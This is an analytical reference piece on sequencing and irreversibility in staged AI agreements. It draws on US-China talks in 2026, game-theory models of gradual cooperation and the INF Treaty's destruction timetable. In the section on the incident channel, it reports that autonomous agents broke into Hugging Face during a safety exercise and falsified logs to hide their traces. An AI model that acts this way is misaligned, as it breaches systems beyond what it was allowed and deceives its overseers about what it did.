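# Sequencing and Irreversibility in Staged Agreements on AI

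## What staged agreements are, and where AI diplomacy stands

A staged agreement is one whose obligations take effect in steps, with later steps conditional on earlier ones. States use staged agreements in arms control and sanctions diplomacy, where no court can force a government to keep its word and each party fears doing its part and getting nothing in return. Several researchers have proposed them for artificial intelligence.

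Suppose two rival states each have ten AI data centres, the buildings full of specialised chips in which companies train and run AI systems, and agree to shut five each. If the first shuts its five and the second then changes its mind, the first has weakened itself, with five data centres against ten. Both governments can foresee this, so each waits for the other and all twenty stay open, even if both would prefer having five each to having ten each.

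Staging gives the states two ways out of the wait. They can divide the bargain into rounds, in which each state closes one site and closes another only after inspectors confirm the first closures. A state whose rival cheats in the first round then has nine sites to the rival's ten, a much smaller loss, which is the starting point of the theory of exchange in small steps. The states can also choose how hard a closure is to reverse. A site with its power off can be running again in days or weeks, while one whose owner has sold the chips and torn out the cooling needs a new construction project. A step that is easy to undo protects the state that goes first but reassures its rival very little. Dismantling a site is more convincing because it is hard to undo, but that also makes it dangerous to do first.

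As far as public sources show, no government has accepted a binding international limit on AI development. The evidence on how such a limit could work comes from theory, from draft texts, from older agreements on missiles, chemical weapons and nuclear programmes, and from a few partial steps, including those the United States and China took in the autumn of 2026.

### Terms

*Reciprocal performance* means that each party carries out its step in return for the other's, at the same time or in an agreed order. *Verification* is how one party checks that another is doing what it promised, for example with inspectors, satellite pictures or meters on power lines. *Detection lag* is the time between a violation and its discovery by the other parties, and *breakout time* is the time a party would need to reach a forbidden capability once it stopped complying. How these two periods compare matters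 more than the length of either. Suppose inspectors visit every 90 days, and a state needs 10 days to restart its closed data centres and another 60 to train a model that the agreement forbids. Its breakout time is 70 days. If it starts the day after a visit, it finishes almost three weeks before the inspectors return. The parties could fix this with monthly visits, or by making the closed sites slower to restart.

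*Withdrawal* means leaving an agreement by the legal route it provides, and the *notice period* is the time between announcing withdrawal and being free of the obligations. A *snapback* clause quickly restores suspended penalties if a party violates the agreement. A *relaxation condition* loosens or ends a limit once the condition is met. For example, a ban on large models might lapse when the parties accept a reliable safety test.

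*Compute* is the computing power used to train or run AI systems. A *training run* is the computation that produces an AI model from data. Engineers measure its size in *FLOP*, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The trained model is a file of numbers called the *model weights*, and anyone who holds the file can copy or delete it.

### Leaving, resuming and the cost of having complied

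*Irreversibility* means how much time and money it takes to undo a step, so it is a matter of degree. It is separate from the law of withdrawal, because the legal right to leave an agreement differs from the practical ability to resume an activity. Both differ from the cost of having complied.

Suppose both states in the example may withdraw on six months' notice. One has switched off its five sites, the other has demolished its five, and both give notice on 1 January. On 1 July both are legally free to resume, but the first is back at full strength within weeks, while the second needs perhaps two years to rebuild. Conversely, a treaty may have no exit clause but require only steps that a government could reverse with a switch. Such a treaty binds that government only as far as the government respects it.

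A state that shuts down its AI sites under an agreement may be able to restart them in a week, but it cannot recover the months and other advantages it lost by complying. During the shutdown, firms in third countries can keep training models, customers can go elsewhere, engineers can take other jobs, and inspectors can learn how the buildings work.

This affects bargaining well before anyone leaves. When the two governments negotiate the second stage, the one that only switched off its sites can credibly threaten to leave. The other's threat is less credible because its rival knows that leaving would put it in a weaker position for two years. An early step that is hard to undo therefore weakens the party that took it in every later negotiation, unless the other party has taken a comparable one.

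### What an AI agreement could ask for

The table lists six steps an agreement on AI could require. Its estimates are rough and assume the deal breaks down soon after the parties take the step.

| Step | What undoing it would take | Who gains if the deal fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting AI incidents to the other side | A state can stop sending reports the same day. It cannot take back those it sent, though they lose value as engineers repair the faults. | The side that received more than it reported |
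| Disclosing the locations of data centres | Nobody can recall the list. The only remedy is to build elsewhere, at great expense and over years. | The side better able to hack, sabotage or strike the sites, and the side that left some off its own list |
| Moving chips to monitored sites | Moving them back: weeks or months of transport and installation, if the host of the site lets them go | The side that kept undeclared chips, and the state on whose soil the monitored sites stand |
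| Destroying chips | Making or buying replacements: months to years, depending on factories and export controls | The side with its own chip industry or a willing supplier |
| Deleting model weights | Repeating the training run, with the same data, code and compute. If a secret copy survives, minutes. | The side that kept a copy, and the side whose models were weaker to begin with |
| Publishing algorithms, the methods that make training cheaper or models more capable | Nothing undoes it | The side that was behind, and every state and firm outside the deal |

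Disclosure is among the least reversible steps in the table, though it looks like a mild first step because it doesn't require a state to give up compute or close buildings. Moving chips is expensive and conspicuous, but a state can move them back. Negotiators who judge reversibility by how drastic a step looks will therefore rank the steps incorrectly.

Deleting a model's weights is very hard to undo unless a copy exists somewhere, in which case it is easy. The other side can hardly prove that there is no copy, so an honest party may make a large sacrifice and get credit for only a small one.

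The same step can also be more reversible for one party than for another, and chips are the clearest example. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that China is "probably many years behind" in making its own AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, is the most advanced that Chinese buyers can get under licence. Bessent has an interest in saying so. But if he is even roughly right, a bargain in which each country destroys 100,000 advanced chips would be harder for China to reverse, because American firms could reorder and Chinese firms might not be able to.

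Disclosure would also affect the two sides unequally. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. A complete Chinese declaration would have to include both, which would help Washington enforce its own export rules. Beijing could not withdraw the information if the talks later collapsed.

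### The dialogue and the incident channel of September 2026

American and Chinese officials have so far agreed only to talk and to exchange warnings, the first row of the table. Their talks on AI began within trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had held a first dialogue on AI during their eighth round of economic consultations. President Xi Jinping was in Washington that week for a state visit, after which each government published its own account of the results.

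*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report on the site ChinaTechNews, quotes nearly matching accounts from the two governments. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council, its cabinet, described a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents".

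President Donald Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", a term researchers normally reserve for systems far beyond human ability. The White House reported that the two leaders had agreed to use it. China's foreign ministry, in a statement quoted by Mint, said it respected the American wording but kept its own. The different terms are harmless while both governments mean the same technology, but they would become a problem if one government later argued that the channel covers only the most advanced systems.

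The published wording leaves most of the practical questions open. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the White House announcement, found no start date for the channel, no description of which incidents would justify using it, and no list of what each side would tell the other. Berkowitz (2026) noted the same gaps in Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu also asked who would be at each end of the line.

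By the definitions above, the arrangement is not yet a staged agreement. The quoted passages contain no limit on compute or training, no verification, no penalty, no withdrawal clause, and no second step that depends on the first. A government that did not answer the telephone would break no written promise. If it left the arrangement, its only loss would be the information it had already revealed.

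Washington and Beijing need a channel for explaining AI incidents to each other. VOA cited a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their traces by falsifying logs. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how either government would assure the other that a similar break-in across the Pacific was not a deliberate attack. A hotline would deliver the explanation quickly, but the listener would have no way to check it, and a government that had ordered an attack would offer the same explanation.

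Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy who is close to the talks, described one possible sequence to VOA. Under it, each government would first need domestic rules requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. This order is sensible because a government cannot share information about incidents that its own companies have not reported to it.

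On the Chinese side, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account with links to the state broadcaster, set out a fuller agenda after speaking to a person involved in the negotiations. According to the version reproduced in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the two countries should begin by agreeing on grades of risk, so that "major risk" means the same thing to both. They should then settle which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what happens to a party that fails to report. Consequences for failing to report would be the first real obligation in the arrangement. However, this agenda comes from only one account, and no American official has publicly endorsed it in these terms.

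Others expected less. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A Chinese scholar whose views appear in the newsletter aisafetychina also thought a sweeping framework was unrealistic, and favoured narrow work on safety testing, terminology and incident communication.

### November 2026

According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit.

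The American side made two claims about what came out of that meeting. Bessent said on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should go ahead on AI's decision alone. The Chinese foreign ministry was more cautious. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, it spoke of keeping AI under human control and mentioned no specific limit on military systems. According to the same article, Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed in November 2024 to leave decisions on nuclear weapons to humans, so the newer understanding is broader, if both sides hold it. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out. Monitoring would be hard because an outsider would have little evidence of whether an officer really weighed a machine's recommendation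 or merely clicked through it, and a government could drop the practice overnight.

Trump made the other claim himself the same day, when he told reporters that he and Xi were going to do "some joint guardrails". This was a change, because he had long argued that regulation would help China win. He did not describe the guardrails, give a timetable or explain how they would apply to the two countries, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

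The next formal round of the dialogue may have taken place on 27 November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, said both sides had confirmed that date and were preparing the round within the trade consultations. No other outlet seems to have given the date, and nobody seems to have published an account of the meeting's outcome. In an opinion article three days earlier, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri urged the governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a system.

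The trade truce between the two countries involves conditional performance, which the AI dialogue does not yet. China has suspended its curbs on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that manufacturers need for chips and military equipment. Its commerce ministry protested that the new American chip rules violated the leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended the suspension anyway. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, described this as patience while Washington decides what it wants, and added that China still had many options. One is to let the suspension lapse at its next deadline, which would restore the curbs without a new announcement.

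## Why parties exchange concessions in small steps

The two states that each agree to close five data centres face what economists and political scientists call a *commitment problem*. Both would gain if both kept the bargain, but neither can bind itself to do its part once the other has gone first. Within a country, courts remove much of this problem. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a company's "right" to be sued is really the power to make a promise. Lenders and customers deal with the company because they can take it to court if it breaks its word. Rival governments can rarely offer each other that assurance.

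Schelling proposed dividing a bargain into small steps. In his example, two parties each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does. If one pays first, the other is tempted to keep its money, and because both foresee this, neither pays. If they split the gift into many consecutive contributions, each can test the other's good faith while risking only one small contribution at a time. The first payment also becomes safer, because both parties can see that cheating at the start would forfeit everything that would have followed.

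When the main issue can't be divided, Schelling suggested that the parties first negotiate minor matters for practice, so that each learns that the other understands the long-term value of good faith. He also noted that when a promise concerns conduct nobody can observe, the parties may have to base the bargain on something they can see. This is one reason proposals for AI limits tend to focus on chips and computing power, which inspectors have some hope of measuring, rather than on intentions.

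### How small the steps have to be

A simple model, devised for this reference, shows what determines the size of the steps. Two parties each owe the other the same total. For each unit handed over, the giver loses *c* and the receiver gains *b*, where *b* is larger than *c*. In every round both parties hand over an instalment at the same time, and each instalment is *r* times the previous one, where *r* is less than 1. Neither party can take an instalment back. If one party stops giving, the other finds out after *d* rounds and ends the exchange for good. Both parties discount the future, valuing a benefit one round away at δ times the same benefit now.

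Let the current instalment be *x*. The next ones are *rx*, *r*²*x* and so on, and after discounting they are worth δ*rx*, (δ*r*)²*x* and so on. These add up to *x*/(1 − δ*r*). A party that complies gains *b* − *c* on every unit:

value of complying = (*b* − *c*) · *x* / (1 − δ*r*)

A party that cheats pays nothing more but goes on receiving for *d* rounds:

value of cheating = *b* · *x* · (1 − (δ*r*)^*d*) / (1 − δ*r*)

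Complying is at least as good as cheating when *b* − *c* ≥ *b*(1 − (δ*r*)^*d*). This simplifies to (δ*r*)^*d* ≥ *c*/*b*, and therefore to

*r* ≥ (*c*/*b*)^(1/*d*) / δ

The instalments must add up to the whole debt. If the first is a fraction *f* of the total and each later one is *r* times the one before, the sum is *f*/(1 − *r*). Setting this equal to 1 gives *f* = 1 − *r*. A larger *r* therefore makes the first instalment smaller and spreads the exchange over more rounds.

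Suppose that each concession is worth twice what it costs, so *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, and that δ = 0.9.

| Rounds before discovery (*d*) | Smallest workable *r* | Largest first instalment | Rounds to deliver 90% of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 44% | 4 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 21% | 10 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 12% | 19 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 7% | 34 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 3% | 70 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 1% | 227 |
| 7 | above 1 | none | never |

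If cheating takes seven rounds to discover, no schedule of concessions works. The cheat stops receiving concessions only after he is discovered, and a loss that distant matters less to him than what he saves by withholding his own. Smaller steps don't help, because they shrink the loss and the saving together. The exchange would work only with faster discovery, more patience or a more valuable bargain.

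The parties could also wait for each check to finish before taking the next step. With *d* = 3, they could hand over 31% of the total, pause until they know that both did so, and then hand over 31% of what remains. The steady schedule in the table starts with a smaller step of 12%, but its first three instalments also add up to 31% before anyone can discover a cheat. Both schedules reach nine-tenths of the total in round 19. Negotiators can take bigger steps if they accept longer pauses, but the overall pace depends on how quickly they can detect a violation.

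If a round lasts three months, δ = 0.9 means that a benefit a year away is worth about 66% of the same benefit today. That would be a steep discount for two governments limiting missiles, but it may be reasonable for AI, where a concession due next year could lose most of its value because the technology has moved on or a new government has cancelled the deal.

### Why a known last step is dangerous

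In the model the instalments get smaller but never end, so each party always has something left to lose. A real agreement, however, has a final step, where a party that withholds its instalment keeps what it would have conceded and loses nothing, so both withhold. Both know this in the second-to-last round, so neither can secure the other's last instalment by delivering its own, and they withhold that one too. By the same reasoning, which game theorists call *backward induction*, they withhold every earlier instalment, and the exchange never begins.

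People don't unravel a bargain this quickly in practice. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) studied experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas, games in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Players who knew which round was the last learned to cooperate as long as the other player did, up to some round, and then defect. As they gained experience, the first defection came earlier. Governments that have watched several agreements fail near the end might also learn to defect earlier.

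The parties can stop the unravelling if something valuable depends on completing the last step. Suppose, with the numbers above and discovery after one round, that the exchange has five instalments of 47%, 26%, 14%, 8% and 4%, each 1.8 times the next. Working backwards, we find that every step is worth taking if cheating at the end would also lose each party something worth about 5% of its total cost. This could be a deposit held by a third country, continued access to a market, or the prospect of another agreement. A fairly small stake can therefore support a much larger exchange, provided the last step is also small.

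An uncertain ending can serve the same purpose. If the parties don't know which round will be the last, each has a reason to avoid jeopardizing rounds that may still come. An agreement on AI that expires on a fixed date doesn't give them this reason, unless they expect to renew it or negotiate something else afterwards.

### What happens when nobody can take a step back

In *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (2002), the economists Ben Lockwood and Jonathan Thomas worked out the general theory of exchanges that the parties can't reverse. Their model has two identical players who each choose a level of cooperation in every period, over an unlimited number of periods. A player's cooperation makes it worse off and the other better off. Both players see all past choices and discount the future at the same rate, and neither can ever lower its level of cooperation.

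Irreversibility has two opposite effects in their model. It limits what a party can gain by cheating, because that party can withhold its next step but can't undo earlier ones. It also limits punishment, because the other party can respond only by withholding its own further steps. If both parties moved to full cooperation at once, they would have no further steps to withhold, so neither could punish the other for cheating. Cooperation therefore has to rise gradually, and it never quite reaches its limit.

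When each additional unit of cooperation has the same cost and the same benefit as the last, up to some ceiling, Lockwood and Thomas found that the best symmetric schedule is the one in the first row of the table, with *r* = *c*/(δ*b*). Cooperation then approaches the ceiling. If δ is no greater than *c*/*b*, there is no cooperation. They also found that when costs and benefits change smoothly as cooperation rises, the parties stop short of the level that is best for both together. In one example, a player's cost is half the square of its own level of cooperation, its benefit equals the other player's level, and the best level for both together is 1. With δ = 0.8, the first step is 0.4, and cooperation never rises above 0.8. Close to the best level, one more joint step hardly benefits either party, but a party that skips its part still saves a real cost. A disarmament process between such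 parties would stall with about a fifth of the disarmament undone, even if both had complied fully.

In a simple case with the same numbers as the table, reversibility determines how large the first step can be, but whether any agreement can survive depends on how quickly cheating is detected. Suppose that the owner of a closed data centre loses 1 per round and the rival gains 2, and that either side can reopen its sites immediately and for free. Both can then close everything in the first round, because cooperation brings each side 1 per round for ever, which is worth 10 today, while a side caught cheating after one round gets only 2. Reversibility doesn't change the limit on detection time. If discovery takes six rounds, cheating brings 9.4 and the deal still holds; if it takes seven, cheating brings 10.4 and the deal fails.

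Lockwood and Thomas reached a similar conclusion when they allowed players to reduce their cooperation by a small percentage each period. This makes cheating more profitable but also makes punishment harsher, and they found that the harsher punishment matters more. Some reversibility therefore helps cooperation. Disarmament is one of their examples of a process that is difficult to reverse, since complex weapons are hard to rebuild.

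Lockwood and Thomas also asked whether it matters who moves first. Players who move simultaneously can always do at least as well as players who take turns, but in the simple case of constant costs and benefits, the difference disappears as players become more patient. For patient governments, then, who takes the first step may matter less than how large the step is. The result assumes that the players are identical, and Lockwood and Thomas acknowledged that players differ in many real situations where irreversibility arises.

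Irreversible investment can also strengthen an agreement by making its continuation more valuable. Chisik (1998) modelled two countries that lower their tariffs gradually. As tariffs fall, firms in each country specialise and build capacity that is useful mainly for trade with the other. Returning to high tariffs would waste this investment, so each country has increasingly more to lose from cheating, and the two can sustain lower tariffs. A closed data centre has no such effect, since its owner gains nothing from it if the agreement continues. Jointly run testing laboratories, or civilian AI services that each country buys from the other, would come closer to Chisik's case. They would have to be expensive for both sides to replace, or the side that could replace them easily would gain leverage over the other.

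### Starting small with an unknown partner

The discussion so far has assumed that both parties know each other's incentives. Governments usually don't, and a rival may have signed an agreement intending to break it. *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 1999) models a long-term partnership in which each partner is unsure of the other's incentives. The partners jointly set the stakes, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray. In the best equilibria, they generally start with low stakes and raise them, and trustworthy partners can achieve lasting cooperation however pessimistic they were at first.

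Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting Small in Project Choice*, describe the assumptions behind this result. Time is continuous, and each player is either a good type, who would cooperate indefinitely if each side knew the other's incentives, or a bad type, who would betray sooner or later. The path of the stakes is fixed in advance, which Watson interpreted as a joint decision by the players. Low stakes at the start let bad types reveal themselves when betrayal does little damage.

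The stakes must also rise slowly, or parties that intend to cheat will wait for higher stakes. In Hua and Watson's model, an employer assigns projects of increasing importance to a worker. Suppose that cooperation at full stakes is worth 1 per round to the worker and δ is 0.9, so that cooperating forever is worth 10. A worker who could gain 8 by betraying the employer at full stakes is reliable, but one who could gain 15 is not. The second worker can betray the employer now or cooperate for one more round and then betray at higher stakes. He does better by waiting if the stakes will rise by more than about 3.7% in the next round. A government that planned to cheat on an AI agreement could reason the same way. It would comply scrupulously with the minor early steps if a major one were due soon, so its record until then would reveal little about its intentions.

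Hua and Watson also summarise laboratory evidence in favour of starting small. In one experiment, people who could choose the stakes of a two-round prisoner's dilemma achieved cooperation by setting low stakes in the first round. In another, groups cooperated more when the experimenters raised the stakes gradually. The participants played for small sums, so the experiments support the reasoning about incentives but can't show that rival governments would act on it.

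In Watson's model, partners raise the stakes over time, whereas in the earlier model the instalments start large and shrink. The two models address different dangers: small early steps protect a party that doesn't know whom it is dealing with, and small late steps keep either side from profiting by cheating at the end. Small early steps don't weaken the incentive to comply, because most of the benefits are still to come. A party facing both dangers would therefore want the largest steps in the middle.

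### When a step changes the balance of power

All these models assume that the parties are as strong at the end of the exchange as at the beginning. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states ever fight, since war is costly and some peaceful settlement should leave both sides better off. He argued that rational states might fail to reach such a settlement because they have private information about their strength and reasons to misrepresent it, or because they can't credibly commit to keeping a bargain that both prefer.

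A shift in power can prevent two states from reaching a settlement that both prefer to war. Suppose that two equally strong states dispute something worth 100, and that each would lose 10 by going to war. If they fight now, each can expect 50 − 10 = 40. Next year one of them will have an 80% chance of winning. It will then expect 80 − 10 = 70 from a war and refuse to settle for less, which leaves the other with at most 30. The declining state therefore does better by attacking this year, although a lasting even split would give both states 50. The rising state would promise that split today, but nothing would stop it from demanding more next year.

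Robert Powell (2006) argued that the same mechanism lies behind preventive wars, attacks by states that fear an enemy's first strike, and conflicts over issues that affect future bargaining power. His examples include Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. Whoever controlled its fortified borderlands would be stronger in the next dispute. Control of chips, data centres and model weights likewise strengthens a party in later disputes.

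The instalment model shows how much a side could lose this way. Suppose the exchange is halfway through and each side still owes 50 units. Under the agreed terms, each would give up 50 and receive concessions worth 100. One side then proposes to deliver only some of its remaining units while demanding all 50 from the other. If the other side would lose nothing by ending the exchange, it will accept no fewer than 25 units, because those are worth the 50 it has to give up. But if its earlier steps have left it exposed, so that it would lose another 20 in a breakdown, it would accept as few as 15 units. Those are worth 30, so it would lose 20 either way. The stronger side only has to ask for new terms to get this, so inspectors would have no violation to detect.

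Small steps only partly protect a party against this danger. They limit the loss at each stage, but many small shifts in the same direction add up, and a government that foresees the total may refuse the first step. A better safeguard is to pair the steps, so that each party gives up something comparable at the same time and neither gains an advantage. The parties can also leave the steps that shift power most until late in the sequence, or compensate a party before it takes a step that weakens it. A promise to compensate it afterwards would have the same commitment problem. An easy exit also gives some protection, and may persuade a cautious state to join, provided the state could still resume what it had stopped.

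Comparable steps would be hard to find for AI, as the example of the United States and China destroying equal numbers of chips showed. China's disadvantage in that example would grow if AI progress were fast, since it could fall permanently behind while it replaced its chips. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

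### RAND's model of the AGI race

Whether staging could work for AI also depends on how tempting it is to race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled this temptation for the research organisation RAND in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They define *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking in most or all economically and militarily important tasks. In the model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety, and one of them is certain to develop AGI. The winner receives a payoff of *A* and the other country receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with a probability *x* below one half. Whenever at least one accelerates, both suffer a shared harm, written *k* here, representing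 dangers such as loss of control or war.

If the rival is already accelerating, a country will always accelerate as well, since it will bear the shared cost in any case. If the rival is holding back, a country gains by accelerating when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *k*

The left side is the value of the better chance of winning. When the inequality holds, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. When *k* is larger, it becomes a *coordination game*, in which each country wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races.

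Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. Accelerating alone then gains a country 0.2 × 80 = 16 before the shared cost *k*. If *k* is 10, a country expects 66 from accelerating alone and 60 if both hold back, so both accelerate and each ends up with 50. If *k* is 25, a country expects only 51 from accelerating alone, so mutual restraint can last.

Abraham and colleagues also examined a repeated version of the game, in which AGI may arrive in any round with a fixed probability. A country that accelerates can provoke its rival to accelerate permanently, and this threat can sustain restraint even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and when a slower pace brings large benefits in the meantime. The threat only works if a country can tell when its rival is cheating, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize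 verification so strongly.

We can apply their model to a staged agreement by adding a detection lag, keeping *k* at 10 and ignoring any profits before AGI arrives. A cheat then gets his advantage of 16 only if AGI arrives before the other country notices, so cheating is worthwhile when the chance of that is above 10/16, or 62.5%. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the agreement survives a lag of nine rounds but not ten. If the chance is 30%, it survives a lag of only two. An inspection schedule that is adequate in the first stage could therefore become too slow later because AGI is closer, even if the rules and the parties' honesty haven't changed.

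Early steps could help by reducing the advantage of accelerating alone. With the same numbers, if limits on chips made a sprint less likely to succeed and raised *x* from 0.3 to 0.4, that advantage would fall from 16 to 8. This is less than the shared cost of 10, so the prisoner's dilemma would become a coordination game. Steps that are hard to undo are useful here because a country can't reverse them quickly when it decides to sprint. But they would have to weaken both countries' ability to sprint by similar amounts. RAND's model can't capture what happens if they don't, because its two countries are identical. It also gives each country only two speeds, so it can't be used to determine how large a first step should be. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge these and other simplifications, including the assumption that both governments assess the benefits and risks the same way.

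In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think the danger is already large enough for restraint, or in RAND's terms, that *k* is large. They start from the usual argument for racing, which assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, they reason, rivals might attack the project before it succeeds, and losing control of the system would threaten even the state that built it. The system would also give whoever controlled it enormous power at home, which Katzke and Futerman consider probably incompatible with liberal democracy. They conclude that the race is a *trust dilemma*, in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only because they expect others to.

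This disagreement matters for the order of steps. In a prisoner's dilemma, every stage needs a penalty for cheating and something left to lose, and a known last step can unravel the whole exchange. In a trust dilemma it doesn't have to, because each country prefers restraint even in the last round if it expects the other to hold back. The early steps then mainly have to reassure each government about the other's conduct. But both governments must believe that racing is dangerous enough to make mutual restraint the better outcome, and one that privately thinks the risk is small will still be tempted to cheat. It might therefore make sense for them to begin by jointly testing AI models for dangerous capabilities and comparing the results, before either closes a data centre.

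## Scheduled destruction under the INF Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention both required governments to destroy weapons on a fixed timetable and in front of foreign inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in 1987 and destroyed their declared missiles within three years of its entry into force. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, gave its members ten years, but the two largest holders of chemical weapons took much longer. Both treaties required irreversible steps, the case that Lockwood and Thomas modelled.

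### Three years of destruction under the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, together with their launchers. According to the history accompanying the text in the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, American negotiators were still proposing interim limits in February 1986. They proposed limiting each side to 140 launchers in Europe, cutting the remainder by half in 1988, and eliminating them all by the end of 1989. The final treaty set zero as the goal from the start, but the parties still made their reductions in steps.

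| Time after 1 June 1988 | What each side had to do or could do |
|---|---|
| First day | Stop producing and flight-testing the banned missiles |
| By day 30 | Hand over updated data on missiles, launchers and sites |
| Days 30 to 90 | Inspect the other side's declared sites to check the data |
| By month 18 | Destroy all shorter-range missiles (500 to 1,000 km) |
| By month 29 | Cut intermediate-range missiles to a number carrying no more than 200 warheads |
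| By month 36 | Destroy the rest |
| Until year 13 | Carry out further inspections |

The two governments had already exchanged lists of their missiles, with the coordinates of each base, when they signed the treaty in December 1987. The US Senate did not approve it until the following May. If the senators had voted no, each government would still have had the other's list. The least reversible disclosure therefore came before either side was legally bound to destroy anything.

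The Soviet Union blew up its first SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads, on 22 July 1988, more than a month before the initial inspections ended. American inspectors watched, as they did at every later Soviet elimination. The United States destroyed its first missile on 8 September. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Elimination Inspections*, part of a history of the American inspection agency, the Soviet Union declared 1,846 missiles and the United States declared 846. The Federation attributes the early Soviet start to this larger total, since the Soviet Union had to destroy more than 900 shorter-range missiles in the first 18 months.

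The ceiling at month 29 was set in warheads, at 200 for each side. According to June 1988 data, American intermediate-range missiles carried 677 warheads and Soviet missiles of deployed types carried about 2,117. To reach the ceiling, the United States had to eliminate about 70% of its force and the Soviet Union about 91%. The Soviet Union therefore had to disarm faster until the two sides were level, and each then gave up its remaining 200 warheads in the last seven months.

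Another rule stopped a party from keeping its best weapons until the end. At month 29, ballistic missiles could not make up a larger share of a side's remaining intermediate-range force than they had in November 1987. All the deployed Soviet types were ballistic, so in practice the rule restrained only the United States, which might otherwise have destroyed its slow cruise missiles first and kept its fast Pershing IIs.

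*INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994), a status report by the American On-Site Inspection Agency, records that the United States destroyed its last cruise missile on 1 May 1991 and its last Pershing II on 6 May, and that the Soviet Union destroyed its last SS-20 on 12 May. Each side therefore had something to withhold until the final month. Cheating at the last step was also less of a danger because inspections continued for another ten years, and a government that cheated in 1991 would have had to hide the missiles throughout.

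### What the destruction left in place

The INF Treaty's protocol on elimination was meant to rule out repair. Crews had to burn or blow up solid-fuel ballistic missiles. They also had to take the mechanism that raised and fired the missile on each mobile launcher and cut its parts in two, at places that were not assembly joints. Each country could destroy up to 100 missiles by firing them, but it couldn't collect flight data beyond what range safety required, so the launches couldn't serve as weapons tests. However, the owner could remove the nuclear warhead and the guidance system before a missile reached the elimination site. Both countries also kept the designs, the engineers and the factories.

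The Votkinsk plant, which had assembled SS-20s, went on assembling a permitted missile with a stage that looked similar from outside. Up to 30 American inspectors at a time lived outside its gates to check vehicles leaving, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a former missile plant in Magna, Utah. Each side could also make short-notice visits to declared sites, and the Federation of American Scientists records that both used all 60 they were allowed in the first three years. By the time the inspections ended on 31 May 2001, the United States had carried out 851 and the Soviet Union and its successors 540, according to International Information Programs, a US government information service. The ban itself had no end date, but after 2001 each government had to rely on its own satellites and intelligence to check it.

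Russian interest in the treaty was already fading. Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died*, a collection of articles and podcasts, mentions a March 2005 blog post about the Russian defence minister approaching his American counterpart about a possible withdrawal. By July 2014, the United States had concluded that Russia was violating the treaty. The disputed weapon was a new cruise missile, the 9M729, so Russia did not need to rebuild the missiles it had destroyed. Russia said the new missile's range put it outside the ban.

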